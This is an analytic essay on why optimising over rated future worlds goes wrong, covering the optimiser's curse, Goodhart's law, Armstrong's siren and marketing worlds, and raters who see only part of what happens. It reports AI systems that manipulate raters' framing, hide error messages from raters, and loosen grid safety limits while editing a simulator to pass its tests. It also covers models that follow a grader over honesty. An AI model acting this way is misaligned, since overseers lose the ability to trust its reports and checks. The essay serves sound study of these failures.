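Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* discusses whether a chain of delegates has any correct answer to reach. It examines the view that something is valuable to a person because an idealised version of that person would value it. On this view, nothing outside the idealisation can show whether the idealisation went well, because its result determines what is valuable.

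Carlsmith illustrates the problem with a version of himself whose brain is the size of a galaxy. "Galaxy Joe" shows him an ideal world, filled with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines that compute something Carlsmith has no concept for. Galaxy Joe compares it to happiness and to abstract jazz, and says "no" is the closest short answer to whether it is conscious. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but Galaxy Joe tells him this would be an enormous mistake. Carlsmith knows he would agree if he went through the process that produced Galaxy Joe, but he can't tell whether that process gives people insight or turns them into something alien.

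A more ordinary example is a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knew in advance that reading it would convert them would still have to decide whether the conversion would be an improvement.

Requiring the last delegate to approve of the process doesn't help much. Someone brainwashed into loving paperclips may be grateful for the brainwashing. *Implementing our considered judgment*, another of Christiano's posts, defines considered judgement by a related test, and it is possible to see how the test could be too easy to pass. A function J answers questions, and a person spends a few days on each question, consulting J whenever they like. Their answers form a new function, R[J]. J reflects their considered judgement if

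J = R[J],

so that further reflection changes nothing. At least one such function always exists, provided that its answers can be random. But if the person simply copies J, every possible J passes, including one that rates the paperclip world at 100.

Adding more reflection has no natural stopping point either. If ten copies of Carlsmith thought for a thousand years, he would wonder why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. Every process seems to need another to check it for mistakes.

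Carlsmith considers that different processes might converge, or at least agree on some things. Probably few of his idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, and any of them might create a better world, by his present standards, than he would without further thought. He also distinguishes his objection from the practical problem of finding a process that people would be happy to defer to, which is the main problem the 2021 procedure needs to solve. A rater could therefore have good reason to use the procedure and still doubt that the last delegate's rating is a world's true value.

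### The procedure applied to World B

Suppose an AI can either start irreversibly building World B today or keep people safe while leaving that option open. The first rater only has to compare people as they would be 24 hours from now under each plan. Both plans might leave everyone fed and healthy tomorrow, so the first few choices may depend on trivial differences, such as a missed meal.

A harder choice might come after thirty years, when a delegate who has studied digital minds has to choose between a successor who stays human and one who becomes digital. Only the digital successor could know the feeling that World B's people have, but choosing that successor would raise Rosati's worry. Spreading the change over many days doesn't remove the difficulty. If each delegate replaced a thousandth of the original brain, every successor would closely resemble the one before, but the thousandth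 successor would be entirely digital.

The result also depends on which histories the AI averages. Suppose delegates who stay human rate World B at 40, and those who become digital rate it at 85. The average is 44.5 if 90 per cent of the acceptable histories keep people human, and 80.5 if 90 per cent make them digital. A preference for familiar conditions would give more weight to the human delegates, who lack the concept needed to judge World B.

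World C could corrupt the chain completely. M predicts what delegates would say, and a delegate with a mind like those in World C would report contentment and might choose a similar successor. An honest AI could reveal the suffering if the question "Do they feel what they report?" were as clear to the person asking as "Is the diamond still there?" It may not be that clear for digital minds, and then narrow elicitation isn't guaranteed to answer it. Careful delegates would stay human until they could distinguish the two worlds.

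This strengthens the earlier argument for waiting. Take the earlier values of 90 for World B, 10 for World C and 60 for the present, and suppose that an attempt to build World B is equally likely to produce either world. Building now is worth 50 on average, which is less than the present. If waiting gives delegates a 50 per cent chance of learning which world they would get, and they build only if they learn that it would be World B, waiting is worth

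0.5 × (0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60) + 0.5 × 60 = 67.5,

before subtracting any cost of delay. The AI can therefore have good reason to wait without anyone today being able to rate World B.

To apply Ruthenis's criterion, investigators would need a separate chain for each person, and would count how many of the final delegates put World B in their top 1 per cent. Two people who agree today might end up with different kinds of final delegate, one human and one digital, who rank World B very differently. Whether World B wins a majority could then depend on how many chains had passed through digital minds.

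## Why the top-rated world is probably overrated

Even if every rater, proxy and delegate is honest, and their ratings of each world are right on average, chance will make some ratings a little too high and others a little too low. An optimiser that picks the highest-rated world will therefore tend to pick one that is worse than its rating, because a world is more likely to come top if its rating is too high.

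### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for decision analysts, who estimate what several options are worth and recommend the one with the highest estimate. In the paper's simplest case, three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed (bell-curve) error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth, on average, 0.85 less than its estimate.

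Real differences between the options weaken the curse, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first calculated. In their 2007 correction, when three options have true values one standard deviation apart, the best option gets the highest rating 73 per cent of the time. The expected disappointment is 0.54, compared with 0.22 in the original paper.

When several options are about equally good, an accurate estimate is unlikely to be the highest. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) considers ten bidders for an item that is worth the same to all of them. A bidder with a perfect estimate makes the highest bid only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. Similarly, if ten worlds are equally good and raters judge one of them exactly right, that world will hardly ever get the top rating.

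To apply this to a large search, let a world's rating be

R = V + E,

where V is its true value and E is an independent error. Both are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so an average world is worth 0. The ratings then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's rating averages 1.41 × 3.24, or about 4.6. Because V and E have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any given rating. The winner is therefore worth about 2.3, and the other 2.3 is error.

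The general formula uses the reliability of the ratings, λ, which is the share of their variance that comes from true value. The winner's rating exceeds its true value on average by

(1 − λ) · s · m,

where s is the standard deviation of the ratings and m is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives this formula for AI systems that improve themselves by keeping the change with the best test result. In the example, λ is 0.5.

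For a million worlds m is 4.86, so the winner's rating averages about 6.9 and its true value about 3.4. The overstatement grows from 2.3 to 3.4, but the larger search still finds a better world. A world worth 3.4 is better than about 99.97 per cent of all worlds, compared with about 99 per cent for one worth 2.3. Errors of this kind are a reason to discount the winner's rating, but not to stop searching.

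They also make it harder to apply Ruthenis's criterion to a person's informed ranking. The top-rated of 1,000 worlds has slightly less than an even chance of truly being in the top 1 per cent.

### Errors with heavier tails than values

Only about one draw in 3.5 million from a normal distribution is more than five standard deviations above the mean. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, so enormous values are rare but not negligible.

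The table compares the normal errors above with heavy-tailed errors that have the same standard deviation. The heavy-tailed errors follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, and true values are normally distributed in both cases.

| Worlds searched | Winner's rating, normal errors | Winner's true value, normal errors | Winner's rating, heavy-tailed errors | Winner's true value, heavy-tailed errors |
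|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 81 | 0.06 |

The kind of error makes almost no difference when there are ten worlds, but with a million worlds and heavy-tailed errors, the top-rated world is hardly better than one picked at random. True values in this model almost never exceed 5, so a rating of 81 must be nearly all error.

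Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They consider only the options with ratings above a threshold t, and then raise t. The expected true value of those options returns to the overall average if:

- the error is independent of true value, and true value has a finite mean;
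- the error is subexponential, which roughly means that when two errors have a very large sum, one of them is almost always responsible for it;
- true values have a sufficiently lighter tail than errors, so that tᵖ · P(V > t) ÷ P(E > t) tends to 0 for some p above 1.

They also prove that the expected true value rises without limit as t grows if true values have no upper limit, the error is independent of true value, and P(E > t + 1) ÷ P(E > t) tends to 0, as it does for normal errors.

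*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies the same question for an optimiser that picks the highest-scoring of N candidates whose true values lie in a limited range. With independent normal errors in the scores, the winner's expected true value approaches the best possible as N grows. With errors whose tails fall exponentially, it levels off somewhere above the average. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the average, usually after an initial rise.

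Winners can keep improving until the search is very large, and only then start to get worse. In Gui and colleagues' simulations of up to 512 candidates, errors with the heaviest tails had already made the winners worse. With only slightly heavy tails, the winners were still improving, although the theory predicts that they will eventually get worse too. Good results from a small search therefore can't show that a larger one is safe.

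Asking people to rank worlds instead of scoring them doesn't correct this overrating, although it protects ratings from some anchoring effects. Gui and colleagues point out that the optimiser's choice depends only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves the same world on top.

The average world could be terrible, so a return to the average may be worse than it sounds. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares what happens if nobody deploys an AI agent with a course of events unrelated to what people want. The unrelated course is typically far worse, because people have spent a long time improving their surroundings and have evolved to suit the Earth, where the air contains the oxygen they need. If the average covers every physically possible arrangement of matter, its value is close to that of a world without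 life.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), the same researchers prove that a sufficiently capable agent will do about as badly as this unless its objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. Their proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, tells you nothing about the value of the others. Real raters can generalise better than that, so the proof probably overstates how much information they would have to give.

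### When errors depend on how good a world is

It is doubtful that rating errors are independent of how good a world is. When a reader gave Worlds B and C the same score of 86, the score was 4 points too low for the good world and 76 points too high for the bad one.

If rating errors depend on a world's true value, they can stop a search from finding the best worlds even when the errors have light tails. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Raters make normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 on worlds worth between −1 and 1, and judge all other worlds perfectly. Their ratings are right on average at every level of value. But nearly all the highest ratings go to worlds worth 1 or less, because only those worlds can be overrated. As the search covers more worlds, the expected value of the top-rated one approaches 1, even though a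 million worlds would include about 30 worth more than 4. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but with these numbers it is 1.

Gui and colleagues prove that if rating errors are normally distributed but vary most for worlds of one particular value, the expected value of the top-rated world approaches that value as the search grows. If raters are least reliable about terrible worlds, a large enough search will therefore end in a terrible world. In one simulation where the top-rated worlds got worse, the scores still had a rank accuracy of 83 per cent, so a test of ordinary accuracy might not have revealed the problem.

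An earlier paper, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, then dropped the assumption that errors are independent of true values. In their first case, the two are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. Among worlds with ratings above a high threshold m, the expected true value is about

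m · (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c).

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, which guarantees that this is positive, so better ratings still lead to better worlds. Without that assumption, the top-rated worlds can be worse than average. For example, if a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, the formula gives −m/4. This happens only if raters very strongly overrate bad worlds and underrate good ones.

In the second case, the rating errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest for the worst worlds. An average world is worth 1 and the worst possible world is worth 0. With one choice of settings, worlds rated above 20 are worth only about 0.0025 on average. Surprisingly, the true value falls faster when the errors have a somewhat lighter tail. To predict the damage, investigators would therefore need to know which worlds the large errors affect, as well as how thick the tail is.

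### Why more raters help only in part

Averaging many ratings removes only some of the error. Each rater's error is the sum of a shared part, which is the same for all raters, and an individual part. If the individual parts are independent, the average of J ratings has an error variance of

(shared variance) + (individual variance) ÷ J.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use this formula for panels of AI judges, but it applies equally to people. Suppose each rater's error variance is 1 and half of it is shared. Averaging ten raters reduces the variance to 0.55, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to 0.5005, which is about what two raters with independent errors would achieve.

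In the search of 1,000 worlds, using a thousand raters instead of one would raise the top-rated world's true value from about 2.3 to 2.6, but its rating would still be about 1.3 too high. If the shared error disappeared too, its true value would reach 3.2.

Raters largely share framing and scope errors, since they may all read the same wording and hardly anyone can picture 10¹⁵ people. Some of these errors don't affect which world is chosen. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that adding the same constant to every score leaves the winner unchanged, so an anchor that raises every world's rating by ten points does no harm here. Shared errors do harm when they differ between worlds, as when raters tend to overrate any world whose people look human.

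Agreement among raters can't reveal how large their shared error is. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that one can add any pattern to the worlds' true values and subtract it from every rater's errors without changing any rating. Investigators therefore need outside evidence of how good the worlds are to estimate the shared error.

A judge that is accurate overall can also choose badly, because an optimiser's choice depends on small differences among the best candidates. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested an AI judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. Across all the answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but using it to pick the best of four captured only 21 per cent of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and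 the judge often gave two answers the same score. Asking it to compare answers directly helped considerably in a separate test with two answers per prompt. People who are good at telling World A from a wasteland might similarly struggle to choose between two excellent worlds.

### Whether errors about strange worlds have heavy tails

One reason to expect heavy tails is that errors can multiply. Investigators might rate one life, then multiply by the population, by how long the world will last, and by the probability that its people have experiences at all. The product of many independent positive factors tends towards a log-normal distribution, which is heavy-tailed.

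Another reason is that raters may occasionally misunderstand a world completely. Such failures could be too rare to show up in any test and still determine which world wins a large search. Gui and colleagues show that if even a small share of the errors are heavy-tailed and the rest are well-behaved, the winner eventually becomes no better than average as the search grows.

The evidence from AI is more reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, systems trained to predict how much people will like a text. The scores mostly looked light-tailed for both random text and text from a language model, although one set was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text also found nothing extreme enough to cause the catastrophic version of the problem. But that search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and errors in rating texts may be a poor guide to errors in rating worlds.

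People's insensitivity to scope might also help. If a rating barely rises with population, a huge mistake about the population will barely change the rating. A limited scale helps less than it seems to, because squeezing all scores into the range from 0 to 100 leaves their order unchanged. If many worlds tie at 100 instead, the optimiser has to choose between them in some other way.

True values may also have heavy tails. If Forethought is right that the best uses of resources achieve far more than almost any others, a few worlds will be extraordinarily good, and Kwa and colleagues' third condition may fail. An extreme rating could then indicate an extraordinary world, but only if raters can recognise one. Raters who hardly respond to size would miss much of what makes such worlds extraordinary, and could still make large mistakes of other kinds.

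Nobody has measured errors in ratings of worlds unlike our own, so the question remains open. Assuming that these errors have light tails seems unsafe in a search of millions of strange worlds, since a few undetected misunderstandings would make the assumption false.

### Measured curves of over-optimisation

Researchers have measured how true quality changes as optimisation grows, though only for AI systems' answers and actions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large "gold-standard" reward model play the part of people. They trained proxy models on its preferences and used the proxies either to train a language model or to pick the best of n answers. Scores from the proxy kept rising, while those from the gold-standard model rose and then fell. For picking the best of n, they fitted the gold-standard score with

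d · (α − β · d),

where α and β depend on the proxy, and d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones. This distance grows slowly, from about 2.4 for the best of 1,000 answers to 3.6 for the best of a million.

The fall in true quality is puzzling if reward models have light-tailed errors, as Kwa and colleagues' tests suggest. They think it probably happens because the errors depend on true quality, so the answers with the largest errors also tend to be bad.

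Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They picked the best of up to 8,192 answers, using proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true score each proxy could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain is exactly proportional to this, a million comparisons produce only about 1.4 times the gain from a thousand. They found that the results resemble those from choosing between normally distributed options on noisy evidence, which is close to the first model in this section.

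Other researchers test reward models on questions with known answers, so they don't need a second model to stand in for the truth. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each question and a reward model choose one. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent with fewer answers and fell to 71.5 per cent when the reward model chose from all 512. On harder and more varied reasoning problems, accuracy fell from 17.3 per cent to 1.7 per cent as the number of answers grew, so the reward model ended up doing much worse than picking an answer at random.

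Such falls do not always happen. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of tasks and reward models, with 32 answers to each question, and found few clear declines, all in writing code. The smaller number of answers may partly explain the difference. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible curves: true quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise then fall, or fall then rise.

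Quality can also fall early when training changes the system that produces the answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a model trained to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, its proxy score rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 separate questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. By the end of training, its answers contained more citations and legal jargon. The model had learned a style that scored well, so chance errors alone don't explain the fall in accuracy.

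### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate before choosing, using what the analyst already believes about the options. For normal values and errors, the adjusted score is

μ + λ · (R − μ),

where μ is the average value of the worlds under consideration and λ is the reliability of the rating. In the search of 1,000 worlds, μ is 0 and λ is 0.5, so a rating of 4.6 becomes 2.3, which is what the winner is worth on average. The adjusted score is the expected true value given the rating, so choosing the highest one no longer creates a bias.

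If all ratings are equally reliable, shrinking them toward μ doesn't change their order, but it can change whether the top-rated world looks better than the present. Suppose that μ is 50, the present is worth 60, and the top-rated world has a rating of 68. With a λ of 0.5, that world's adjusted score is 50 + 0.5 × (68 − 50) = 59, which is less than 60, so people should keep the present.

The adjustment can change the worlds' ranking when some ratings are less reliable than others. Suppose World A has a rating of 80 with a reliability of 0.9, and World B has a rating of 95 with a reliability of 0.3. Their adjusted scores are 77 and 63.5, so World A now ranks first. This protects people from strange worlds that raters have overrated, but it also rejects strange worlds that are excellent. If World B is actually worth 90, the adjustment has led people to choose the worse world.

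Yu and colleagues tested a related method, which subtracts points from answers that look unlike the language model's usual ones. When the reward model chose from 512 answers, the method raised accuracy from 71.5 to 81.1 per cent on the school problems, and from 1.7 to 11.0 per cent on the harder set. Picking the most typical-looking answer without the reward model did better on the harder set, at 22.1 per cent.

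Shrinking works only if μ and λ are about right. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) warns that wrong prior beliefs leave some of the bias in place. Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical model, which uses the estimates themselves to infer what the options are like as a group. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions a similar analysis that its author helped to publish a year after Smith and Winkler's.

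For worlds, shared error makes λ hard to estimate. Investigators can measure individual error from how much raters disagree, but they can't measure shared error that way. In the earlier example of a thousand raters, where the true values have a variance of 1 and the shared error has a variance of 0.5, the average ratings would look almost perfectly reliable, although λ is about 0.67. Investigators who trusted the raters' agreement would leave the winner's rating of about 4.0 almost unchanged, when the world is worth about 2.6.

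Heavy-tailed errors call for a different adjustment. With the heavy-tailed errors in the table, a world rated 3 is worth about 1.5 on average, while a world rated 8 is worth only about 0.5. Halving both ratings would wrongly put the second world first. To know at what point a higher rating becomes a bad sign, investigators would need to know how often extreme errors occur, but those are the errors they have the least evidence about.

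## Worlds that only look good to their inspectors

The optimiser's curse comes from chance errors, but ratings can also go wrong because some feature of a world makes people rate it too highly. A large search will find worlds with that feature even if it adds nothing to their value. Stuart Armstrong (2014), in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, argues that the world such a search selects may have little merit except that it passes inspection.

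### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong starts with an AI that means harm but has to be truthful. It designs possible worlds and shows them to people, each with a plan for bringing it about. If people approve a world, the AI carries out the plan exactly. It can do harm only by choosing which worlds to show.

Such an AI would offer a siren world, which looks irresistible but hides something terrible. Armstrong imagines one that seems complicated and frightening at first but hints at something more. The closer an inspector looks, the more it seems to confirm their ideas about a good life, including some they have never put into words. Whenever they raise a doubt, they find a new reassurance. Its suffering is hidden in parts too complex for a human mind to examine.

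Armstrong's term "inspection criteria" covers people's values, the places they choose to look, the measures they use to summarise what they see, and any clever plans for finding out what is really going on. A future universe is far more complicated than these criteria, so a designer can satisfy all of them and still have room for a huge amount of suffering.

If an AI could design a siren world, that world is already one of the possible worlds, so an unlimited search for the world that best meets the criteria will come across it even if no one designs it.

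Truly good worlds may outnumber siren worlds among the high scorers, because a siren world needs both the suffering and the means to hide it, and being happy may be easier than faking happiness. Armstrong accepts this, but thinks that both kinds face stronger competition from marketing worlds, where everything is devoted to seeming good. A marketing world need not hide any evil, and anything bad about it is a side effect. For example, unlike people in a truly good world, its people would spend their days announcing that they are happy if each announcement raised the score.

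Armstrong compares two superintelligent designers competing for the higher score on a scale they both know. One has happy people whom it doesn't compel. The other has human-like puppets and can make them appear to feel anything, without human observers noticing. The designer with the puppets has more ways to raise its score.

Extra checks don't remove the problem, because they become part of the criteria. If a world has to pass a summary test, an automated examination and a human inspection, the search will find worlds that pass all three. Marklund and colleagues imagine a similar case in which an AI maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for avoiding outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the AI loosens the limits. It then changes the simulator so that the software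 still passes, which creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. People can usually fix a failure like this once they notice it, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance.

### Who writes the description

An optimiser that describes its own worlds can choose both the world and what people hear about it. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) lists ways an AI that learns its values by asking people questions could influence their answers if it had reason to prefer some of them. It could pick whom to ask, wait until they were tired, use ambiguous words or ask leading questions. It could also choose which version of a dilemma to present, since people react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train into one person and to pushing someone in front of the train, although the two cases are formally similar.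 In extreme cases, the AI could threaten people or take over the channel that carries their answers.

A rule against lying would only partly stop an optimiser from making bad worlds look good to raters. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, two true descriptions of the same options led majorities to opposite choices. An optimiser that could test thousands of true descriptions on a good model of the raters might well find larger effects.

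Investigators can take this power away by having someone else describe the worlds, or by fixing a form that every description must follow. The optimiser then picks only the world, so a bad world no longer passes just because someone found a flattering way to describe it. But the optimiser can still pick a world that looks good on the fixed form, and the completed forms for Worlds B and C would be identical.

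A world can also contain messages meant to persuade its inspectors, so even an accurate picture of it can manipulate them. A commenter on Armstrong's 2014 post imagines inspectors who look at an accurate picture of a random spot on Earth in a possible future. In that future, an AI that turns everything into paperclips has covered the planet with billboards that argue persuasively for building the AI and explain how to do it. An inspector reads one and follows the instructions.

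Another commenter suggested that the designer hand over the whole design in an open format, so that people and other AIs could work out for themselves what the inhabitants were like. This would expose a false claim about food or prisons, but it would expose World C only if the examiners knew which computer processes involve feelings.

### A visible and a hidden good

A small model shows how a search can produce a poor world without any lies or chance errors. A world has a budget of 10 to divide between a visible good, v, and a hidden good, h. Its true value is

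V = √v + √h, where v + h = 10.

For example, v might be how healthy people look and h how they feel. Because of the square roots, each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before, so an even split is best and is worth 2√5, or 4.47. An optimiser that maximises what inspectors can see spends the whole budget on v and produces a world worth √10, or 3.16.

The last unit of v accounts for almost two-thirds of the total loss, since the world is still worth 4.24 when v is 8 and 4.00 when v is 9.

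An inspector who sees v and assumes that the hidden good, h, is about as plentiful will rate the winning world at 2√10, or 6.32. That is twice its true value and more than any world in the model can be worth. A thousand inspectors who reason this way will all give the same rating, so averaging their ratings won't reduce the error. An inspector who knows the budget can work out that nothing is left for h, and will rate the world correctly.

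This is a simple case of the model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, in which every attribute that the optimiser's function omits falls to its minimum. The paper illustrates this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but tell the system to maximise only the first two, which are easier to measure. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. This happens whichever two attributes they choose.

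A second theorem in the paper assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under that assumption, optimisation will eventually take the true value below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. In the model above, the hidden good can't fall below zero, so the true value stops falling at 3.16. If people's feelings could fall six units below zero, with each of those units subtracting one point and freeing one more unit for appearances, the winning world would be worth √16 − 6, or −2. World C, where people may be in agony, is more like this version.

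### Whether being good is cheaper than faking it

Several commenters on Armstrong's post doubted that marketing worlds would win. One argued that the things people value support each other. If someone asks for a fast, efficient and durable car and forgets to mention aerodynamics, they won't get a car shaped like a brick, because it would be slow. Similarly, the society with the most freedom, education and equality would probably have little crime. Armstrong replied that resources are finite, so although some worlds may have plenty of two goods, the world with the most of one might not have much of the other. Someone else pointed out that a brick-shaped car could be fast if one removed the air first.

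The model can include faking as a third use of the budget. Let f be the amount spent on making the hidden good seem present, and let c be the cost of faking one unit of it. The optimiser then maximises

√v + √(h + f ÷ c), where v + h + f = 10,

although the true value is still √v + √h. The table gives the winning world under different assumptions.

| What the optimiser maximises | Visible good | Real hidden good | Faking | True value |
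|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.47 |
| Visible good only | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |
| √v + ½√h (half the hidden good's value shows) | 8 | 2 | 0 | 4.24 |
| Appearance, when faking costs twice as much as the real thing | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.47 |
| Appearance, when faking costs 10 per cent less than the real thing | 4.7 | 0 | 5.3 | 2.18 |

If faking the hidden good takes more resources than producing it, the optimiser produces it and inspection works perfectly. If faking takes even 10 per cent fewer resources, the optimiser produces none of it. The winner then looks worth 4.59, only 3 per cent more than the best honest world, but is really worth less than half as much. Imperfect inspection can still do well when nobody can fake the evidence. In that case, if inspectors can see half of the hidden good's value, the winner is worth 95 per cent as much as the best world.

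Some goods are probably harder to fake than others. Feeding people may be the easiest way to make them look well fed to a doctor, but a program that prints "I am content" could be far simpler than a digital person who is content. Inspection should therefore work better for the goods in World A than for those in World B.

A further objection is that siren worlds must be very rare. A siren world has to contain something that understands people's values well enough to fool them, whereas a good world needs only the understanding. Armstrong agreed that siren worlds are rare but denied that this helps, because the search picks the world with the highest score, not the most common kind. In the model, a tiny advantage in appearance decides the winner, which supports his reply. Another commenter thought that such bad worlds might not be so rare, because if people nearly succeed in giving an AI good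 values, the world it creates could look much like a siren world.

A high score for appearance doesn't by itself make a world worse than its rivals. One commenter noted that if appearance and true value are unrelated among the worlds that meet some minimum standard, the top-scoring world should on average be as good as a random one that meets it. A second commenter gave a reason to expect worse. Improving a nearly perfect world gets steadily harder, while exploiting a bias in the inspectors stays about as easy, so a search for higher scores will eventually exploit the biases. The commenter added that the top-scoring world could still be very good, though not nearly the best.

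A commenter who appears to be Christiano asked why anyone would make the search more powerful than the evaluation. The question is serious because, in the model, a stronger evaluation makes faking harder. The reply was that a powerful search requires only a powerful AI, while an excellent evaluation would mean that people had essentially solved the problem of giving an AI their values.

Some of this can be tested. One commenter suggested giving an AI half of people's known requirements and counting how often the worlds it picks also meet the other half. *damiensnyder's shortform* quotes another proposal, to find the image that most strongly triggers a cat-recognition program and see whether it looks like a cat. The experiments with reward models were a similar test on text, and the top-scoring answers were sometimes better than ordinary ones and sometimes much worse.

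### Raters who see only part of what happens

AI developers already rely on people who can't see everything they are rating. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a system's outputs, and training pushes the system towards what they prefer. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) noted in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that ChatGPT's users rated its answers without seeing the web pages it had read, and worked out mathematically what training on such ratings would produce.

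The rater in their theory resembles a reader who fills the gaps in a description. From the evidence, the rater forms a belief about what happened, then gives the average value of the possibilities. If R is this rating and V is the true value, the rater's errors are

E⁺ = max(0, R − V) and E⁻ = max(0, V − R),

for rating something too high and too low.

Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two faults. A system shows deceptive inflation if it gets a better rating than the truly best system and makes people overrate it more. It shows overjustification if it makes people underrate it less than the truly best system but does worse work as a result. Their main theorem applies when what happens fully determines what the rater sees. If a system gets the best possible ratings but isn't truly the best, and the truly best system doesn't get the best ratings, then the top-rated system must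 show at least one of the two faults.

In their examples, an assistant installs software and a rater sees only the log. If an installation fails, the assistant can hide the error message, and the rater can't tell whether it hid a failure or never tried. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, training teaches the assistant to hide its failures. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no trace in the log. If the rater is too suspicious of missing output, the assistant learns to produce long logs that nobody wants to read.

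Armstrong's siren worlds are extreme cases of deceptive inflation. In a marketing world, people may really be happy but spend their days proving it. This is a case of overjustification, and it wastes resources without deceiving anyone.

Correcting for what raters can't see helps, but not always. Lang and colleagues simulated four versions of their examples. Standard training chose the wrong action in all four, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs chose the right one in three, once by luck. It failed in the fourth for lack of information. If a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, no number of ratings can show how much the rater would mind the suppression. Ratings of Worlds B and C have the same limit.

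In theory, a rater who knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly would not be misled, even without seeing anything. Like the inspector who knows the budget, the rater could work out what the evidence leaves out. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and it would be even less realistic if the optimiser could search more worlds than anyone can imagine.

### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

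In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) tested this with people, who judged whether a language model's answers were correct before and after it was trained with RLHF. Their verdicts were then compared with the known answers. Earlier research had used flawed rewards that invited cheating, but this study used ordinary ones. After training, people's false positive rate, which measures how often they accepted wrong answers, rose by 24 per cent on questions about a text and by 18 per cent on programming problems. The models were much weaker than today's, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but they show that training can make raters less accurate even if nobody intends it.

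Newer experiments test whether models learn to aim at the rating itself. A model that does what its developers want and a model that does whatever earns reward behave identically as long as the reward matches the developers' wishes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tell them apart by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader, an automated program that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. If the copy trained on the first set then favours finishing the task over honesty more than the other copy does, the model is following the grader.

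The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time after reading that it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's preferences also influenced the model more, on average, as training went on, while the relative influence of other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed comparatively little.

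Training a model to cheat strengthened the effect. When Højmark and colleagues tested versions of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, that had learned to cheat on programming tests, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

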